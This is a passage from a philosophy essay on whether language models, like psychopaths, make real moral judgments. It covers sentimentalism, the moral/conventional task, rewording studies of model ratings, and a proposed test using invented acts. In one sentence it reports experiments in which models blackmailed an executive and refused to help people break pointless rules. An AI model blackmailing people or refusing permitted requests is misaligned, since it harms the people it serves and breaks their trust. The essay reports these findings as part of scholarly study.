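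Even if Roskies is right about the patients, her conclusion doesn't carry over easily to psychopaths or models. The patients she describes learned to use moral words before their injuries, presumably with normal emotions, so "wrong" plausibly still means to them what it did before. A psychopath may never have had the normal reaction, and a model had no earlier stage at which the word had a fuller meaning for it.

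Victor Kumar argues in *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016) that psychopaths have an impaired capacity for moral judgment and make what he calls proto moral judgments. On his view, psychopaths who lack moral motivation are not counterexamples to internalism, because their judgments are not full moral judgments. He still rejects internalism because he thinks it can't explain psychopaths' deficits. His view fits the evidence better than the view that the capacity is fully intact or the view that it is missing, since psychopaths seem to judge hitting normally but to be more lenient about frightening people and about accidents.

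Sinnott-Armstrong's priming test is hard for a prisoner to fake, but a language model would probably pass it without any moral understanding. Training on text makes negative words more probable after "murder" because people write them together. The test is informative about people because they can learn the rule against murder and still lack the negative reaction, whereas a model's reaction could be a word association.

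Tovar-Bohórquez's standard is more demanding. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) write in *Beyond Verdicts* that a model's ability to understand moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on that understanding. Models blackmailed an executive in one experiment and refused to help people break pointless rules in another, so they can behave worse than their verdicts or more strictly than their verdicts require. But people also lie while believing that lying is wrong. An internalist requires only that a moral judgment bring some motivation with it, so we would need to know whether a model's verdict has any influence on what it does, even when other influences outweigh it.

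Roskies doesn't require motivation, so on her view a model could make moral judgments if it has moral beliefs, which requires having the concepts those beliefs use. Kumar's standard allows for degrees. A model might treat cruelty as serious and wrong everywhere but abandon its verdict whenever a user disagrees, which would count against its regarding the matter as objective. But a model could also learn all four of Kumar's features separately from text that describes how people talk about morality. Similarly, fool's gold has some of gold's visible properties, and chemists tell the two apart by what produces those properties.

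### A machine as a counterexample to sentimentalism

The argument from machines against sentimentalism can be put in four steps:

1. Anyone who passes the moral/conventional task makes moral judgments.
2. A language model passes the task.
3. The model has no affect.
4. Therefore, moral judgment does not require affect.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but all of them are open to doubt. The second is untested, although it would be surprising if current models failed on the usual items. Some researchers already argue from what models can do. Yuhan Fu's thesis, for instance, argues from the performance of language models that machines can engage in moral cognition. Fu uses this to argue against the idea that moral cognition is a specialised ability, not against sentimentalism.

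Other papers assume the third premise. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, which tests GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless acts that people strongly condemn, describes the models as lacking emotional experience. Even if that is true, the models might still have states that function like emotions without being felt.

The argument would count most strongly against the view of Jesse Prinz and Hanno Sauer. According to Eggers, they hold that emotions constitute moral judgments, and that the evidence shows emotions are necessary and sufficient for them. If the judgment that hitting is wrong consists of an emotion, nothing without emotions can make that judgment, however it learned the rule. A single real moral judgment made without emotion would therefore refute their view.

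Many sentimentalists can reply that their theory is about human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, the classical sentimentalists mainly wanted to know which feature of human nature explains why people approve of something or blame someone. A machine that reaches the same verdicts by another route doesn't show what that feature is. Blair can give this reply without changing his theory, since he set out to explain how a boy learns from his sister's crying. Prinz and Sauer can't, because their claim is about what a moral judgment is. Anyone who concluded from Blair's study that drawing the distinction requires emotion would have to say instead that people normally learn to draw it through emotion.

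Another reply is that a model's judgments derive from people who had emotions. Its training text includes angry letters, victims' memoirs and parents' explanations of why you mustn't hit people, and the people who rated its answers had feelings too. This is true, so a model's success wouldn't show that the distinction could arise in a world where nobody had ever felt anything.

But the reply changes the sentimentalist claim. If a model can acquire the distinction from text, then an individual can draw it without feeling anything, provided that someone earlier in the chain of learning did feel something. Emotion would be necessary for a community to invent morality but not for each member to make moral judgments. Similarly, someone born blind can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, but only because other people can see. A moral community might therefore include some members who lack the relevant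 feelings, so psychopaths who pass the task would no longer be puzzling.

It would be hard to test whether a model's correct answers depend on emotion, even if only in the people who wrote its training text. Researchers could train a small model on text without any descriptions of distress, but the remaining text would still contain rules and judgments that people arrived at partly through emotion.

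A sentimentalist could also argue that the model has affect. The effects of emotional wording that Saim and Jiang found are weak evidence of affect, and the emotion-like states in Claude are stronger evidence. If such a state proved necessary for the model's answers about permission, the model's success would support a functional version of sentimentalism.

However, a sentimentalist should not rely on all of these replies at once, because a model that merely copies a distinction that came from other people's feelings needs no counterpart of those feelings to draw it. If sentimentalists wait for the experiment's results before deciding whether the model is copying or needs such a counterpart, no model could refute their theory.

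The remaining option is to reject the first premise and say that a model uses "wrong" only in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. But sentimentalists could then no longer use Blair's study as evidence, just as they can't if they say the same of psychopaths who pass. The argument from machines is therefore a much bigger problem for Prinz and Sauer's view than for Blair's or the classical sentimentalists'. It isn't a problem for any of them if the model passes because the questions were in its training data.

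### Harm, or the words that go with it

For fifty years, psychologists have written about test items involving hitting, hair-pulling and pyjamas. If a model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data probably includes these items, the expected answers and the theory behind them. The model could then give the textbook answers even if it couldn't judge an act the textbooks don't mention.

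This is a general problem with moral tests for models. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that 66 used fixed test items, which may have been in newer models' training data. In almost all the papers, the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts, and only one made models find those facts in a raw stream of information. The relevant facts are also already picked out in Turiel's items, since a story about pushing a child off a swing contains little else.

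According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, May and researchers at Google DeepMind have argued in *Nature* that current methods do not prove moral competence. A model may reach a good answer from morally relevant considerations or from something else that happens to correlate with them.

Researchers can separate these by changing a scenario's meaning while keeping most of its words. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 scenarios from earlier studies. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave both versions to GPT-3.5, a mini version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments.

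| Original / reworded scenario | People's ratings | GPT-4 mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.9 / 0.5 | −3.9 / −3.8 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito | −2.4 / 1.2 | −3.5 / −3.3 |
| Shaking a crying baby until it has brain damage / a crying baby doll until its battery dies | −3.5 / −1.6 | −4.0 / −3.5 |
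| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 / −1.4 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Setting traps for stray cats / for rats | −2.8 / 1.2 | −4.0 / −1.6 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the correlation between ratings of the original and reworded versions was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4 mini. One could therefore predict GPT-4 mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios almost exactly from its ratings of the originals. On average, rewording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points and GPT-4 mini's by 0.4.

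The doll example is the most informative about whether the model has a concept of harm. The rewording removes the victim but keeps the crying and the shaking, and the model still gives nearly the worst possible rating, as one would expect from surface learning. The model could have read the strange sentences as misprints, such as "shave" for "shame", but the instructions specified that surprising words were not errors.

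These results don't show that language models in general ignore meaning. GPT-4 mini responded to the difference between cats and rats, though less than people did. Llama and Centaur had correlations of 0.80 and 0.83, and neither differed reliably from the human figure after correction for multiple tests. All four models are also old by now. People made reading mistakes too. They gave an average rating of 1.8, clearly on the ethical side, to someone who helps a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection, presumably because many of them misread "into" as "across".

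A model can also go wrong in the opposite way, by changing its verdict when only the wording changes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues describe earlier work in which rewording reversed models' verdicts even though the moral content stayed the same. Someone with a concept of harm should change her verdict when there is no longer a victim, but not when the same victim is described differently.

Evidence about newer models is more encouraging. For an earlier benchmark, MoReBench, philosophers wrote checklists of the considerations that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and models' answers covered only some of them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write the checklists themselves. Those by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at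 moral reasoning than researchers had thought.

Models can clearly identify the considerations people raise about a dilemma. Four small, older models captured between 81 and 86 percent of them, and one, Mistral 7B, did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the small models did much worse than the large ones when they wrote ordinary answers to the dilemmas. Since identifying considerations hardly distinguishes the weakest model from the strongest, it probably requires little more than familiarity with what people usually say on such subjects. A model might list "the victim's pain" for both the baby and the doll.

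### Do the scores predict anything?

Psychologists who give people questionnaires hope the scores will indicate how those people behave elsewhere. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether questionnaire scores do this for language models. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations, and then ordinary tasks in which the same attitudes might appear. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people on moral dilemmas.

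The questionnaire scores looked sensible when compared with each other. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, as people do. But the scores didn't predict behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words like "warm" and "generous".

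Reversing the order of the answer options also changed many answers. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 percent of the items on the sexism questionnaire.

The evidence is weaker for morality than for prejudice. The moral questionnaire measures agreement with general statements, such as that it can never be right to kill a human being. A model can endorse respect for authority in general but still advise a particular user to stand up to her boss. Jung and colleagues could compare scores with behaviour in only 16 models, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. They also didn't use the moral/conventional task, which consists of questions about particular acts.

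In a study that MINT Lab describes, Nunes and colleagues (2024) tested judgment more directly by comparing the general values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their verdicts on particular wrongs. The values explained 1 to 10 percent of the variation in the models' verdicts, compared with 17 to 38 percent in people's. MINT Lab takes this to show that models can't transfer principles from one context to another. MINT Lab may be right, but the comparison could be unfair to the models. People differ in their values, and those differences can show up in their verdicts. If a single model's answers vary only by chance between runs, differences in the values it endorses won't explain differences in its verdicts, even if the same concept guides all its answers.

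Low scores on this kind of validity matter a great deal for predicting what a model will do, but they matter less to the question about harm. The psychopaths in Cima's study knew right from wrong and apparently didn't care, so a respondent can base its verdicts on a concept without acting on those verdicts. The rewording study is more relevant because it concerns the verdicts themselves.

### Rules that people learn from each other

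Learning about harm from text shouldn't count against models, because people learn much of what they know about harm from being told. Most parents have never seen lead poisoning, but they keep old paint away from their children because doctors say it is dangerous. Sentimentalists accept this too. Nichols thinks people learn the rules from others, and Prinz, as Tovar-Bohórquez explains, thinks people acquire even the emotional dispositions through social learning.

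The three-year-olds who judged acts described in nonsense words also relied only on an adult's testimony. One might object that children already know what pain is, so they understand what the adult is telling them. Nerantzi (2025) argues in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* that one must know pain from experience to understand what it means to harm someone. On her account, psychopaths and AI systems both lack moral emotions, but psychopaths are conscious and have a pathological deficit, whereas AI systems can't have such emotions because they aren't sentient. She also cites evidence that psychopaths tolerate more pain than other people and that this tolerance is associated with indifference to others' pain.

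Her claim may be right about harm that consists in pain, but it is less convincing about harm in general. Someone who buys a fake concert ticket loses money, and a patient may die of a painless tumour. A person can understand both harms without remembering any pain. They need to understand that people have interests and that certain events set those interests back, and there is no obvious reason why they couldn't learn this from testimony. A model might therefore have a concept of harm that is adequate for sorting violations and still have no idea what being hit is like.

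In *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (2011), the philosopher A. E. Denham imagines, by way of comparison, someone who can see lines and colours but can't see a picture as a picture of anything, which sometimes happens after brain damage. He could learn to identify simple images by measuring the positions of the lines and looking them up in a rule book. He would say "tree" when other people do, without ever seeing the tree in the picture. The book would have to be very long to cover more than a few standard images.

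Denham uses the example to defend Iris Murdoch's view that moral understanding depends on responding to other people, and she thinks that psychopaths lack something similar. But her reader with the rule book at least gets his answers from the lines, which make the drawing a picture of a tree. Someone who read only the captions would be worse off. He would do just as well in a gallery with accurate captions, but changing the captions would reveal that he relied on them. A model with a concept of harm but no feeling would be like the reader with the rule book, and a model with only surface learning would be like the one who reads only captions.

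### A test with invented acts

A better test would use invented acts that are new to both models and people. For example, in a fictional village, to "dorrel" a lamp is to turn it to face north. In the harmful version, dorrelling a lamp leaves whoever sits beside it unable to see clearly for an hour, and a visitor is sitting there. In the harmless version, dorrelling makes the lamp hum for an hour in an empty room. Each version has one variant where the village forbids dorrelling and another where all the villagers have agreed that anyone may do it and nobody minds.

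| | The village forbids it | The village allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor can't see for an hour | Wrong | Still wrong |
| Nobody is affected | Wrong | Fine |

We would expect these answers from somebody who classifies violations by harm. The person affected is a visitor because, if that person were a villager, the villagers' agreement might count as consent, as it probably did for the commandos. The villagers must not mind the harmless act once they allow it, or a respondent could reasonably count their distress as harm.

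The two acts must also seem equally bad while the ban is in force. Otherwise a respondent could pass just by judging which act seems worse. The researchers could make the harm small and the ban important, for example by setting the harmless act on the most solemn night of the year. They would then ask a separate group to rate how bad each forbidden act is, and keep only the pairs with about equal ratings.

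The researchers would write every story in two ways. The usual wording describes the harmful act with words like "blinded" and "screamed" and makes the harmless act sound dull. The swapped wording describes the harmful act mildly and the harmless act violently. For example, the visitor quietly finds that he can't make out the room until the hour is over, while in the harmless version the lamp shrieks and spits in the empty room. The group that rates badness would also see the swapped versions, so that the pairs stay matched.

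Three invented respondents each judge many such acts. The first, a harm-tracker, judges each act by what happens to the visitor. The second, a word-matcher, condemns any act that is described in alarming words or banned. The third gives each act a badness score and lowers it when the village allows the act. The figures are the percentage of acts that each respondent calls wrong.

| Respondent and wording | Harmful, forbidden | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, forbidden | Harmless, allowed |
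|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-tracker, usual wording | 90 | 85 | 90 | 10 |
| Harm-tracker, swapped wording | 90 | 85 | 90 | 10 |
| Word-matcher, usual wording | 90 | 85 | 90 | 10 |
| Word-matcher, swapped wording | 90 | 10 | 90 | 85 |
| Badness score, either wording | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 |

The harm-tracker and the word-matcher give identical answers in the usual wording, so even invented acts would not distinguish them if the researchers described every injury in the usual terms. The swapped wording separates them completely. The badness score fails in both wordings because the two acts in each pair are equally serious.

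A real model would probably fall between the harm-tracker and the word-matcher. Let U be the percentage for harmful, allowed acts minus the percentage for harmless, allowed acts under the usual wording, and let S be the same difference under the swapped wording. The effect of harm is then (U + S)/2, and the effect of wording is (U − S)/2. The harm-tracker has U = 75 and S = 75, so the effect of harm is 75 and the effect of wording is 0. The word-matcher has U = 75 and S = −75, which gives 0 for harm and 75 for wording. A model with U = 70 and S = 30 would score 50 for harm and 20 for wording, so harm would influence its verdicts more than wording would.

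The researchers should also ask the model what happened to the visitor. If it calls the act fine because it missed the injury, it has misread the story. But if it reports the injury and still calls the act fine, it has a concept of harm that doesn't determine its verdict, at least when the village allows the act. People would need to take the same test, since some will miss the injury in the swapped wording, as they seem to have missed the busy intersection.

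A model that has read about Turiel might recognise the design and infer that harmful acts are supposed to stay wrong when an authority allows them. It would still have to work out from the story whether dorrelling a lamp harms anyone, because neither the theory nor any published answer covers that.

The same is true of someone who uses "wrong" in inverted commas, only predicting what other people would condemn. He can rely on memory when asked about hitting, but nobody has ever condemned dorrelling. To predict that people would object to it, he has to notice that the visitor can't see and know that people object to this kind of thing. He therefore needs a concept of harm even if he doesn't care about the visitor. Success on this test would be good evidence that a model has such a concept, but it wouldn't show whether the model makes sincere moral judgments or whether anything in it functions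 like emotion.

Prisoners high in psychopathy could also take the test. Cardinale and Marsh suggested that such people judge physical harm normally because they can reason from a familiar rule against it. No familiar rule covers lamps, so if these prisoners still condemned the harmful act after the village had allowed it, they would have shown more than memory of a rule. If they accepted it while other prisoners of similar intelligence condemned it, the result would finally match what Blair predicted in 1995.
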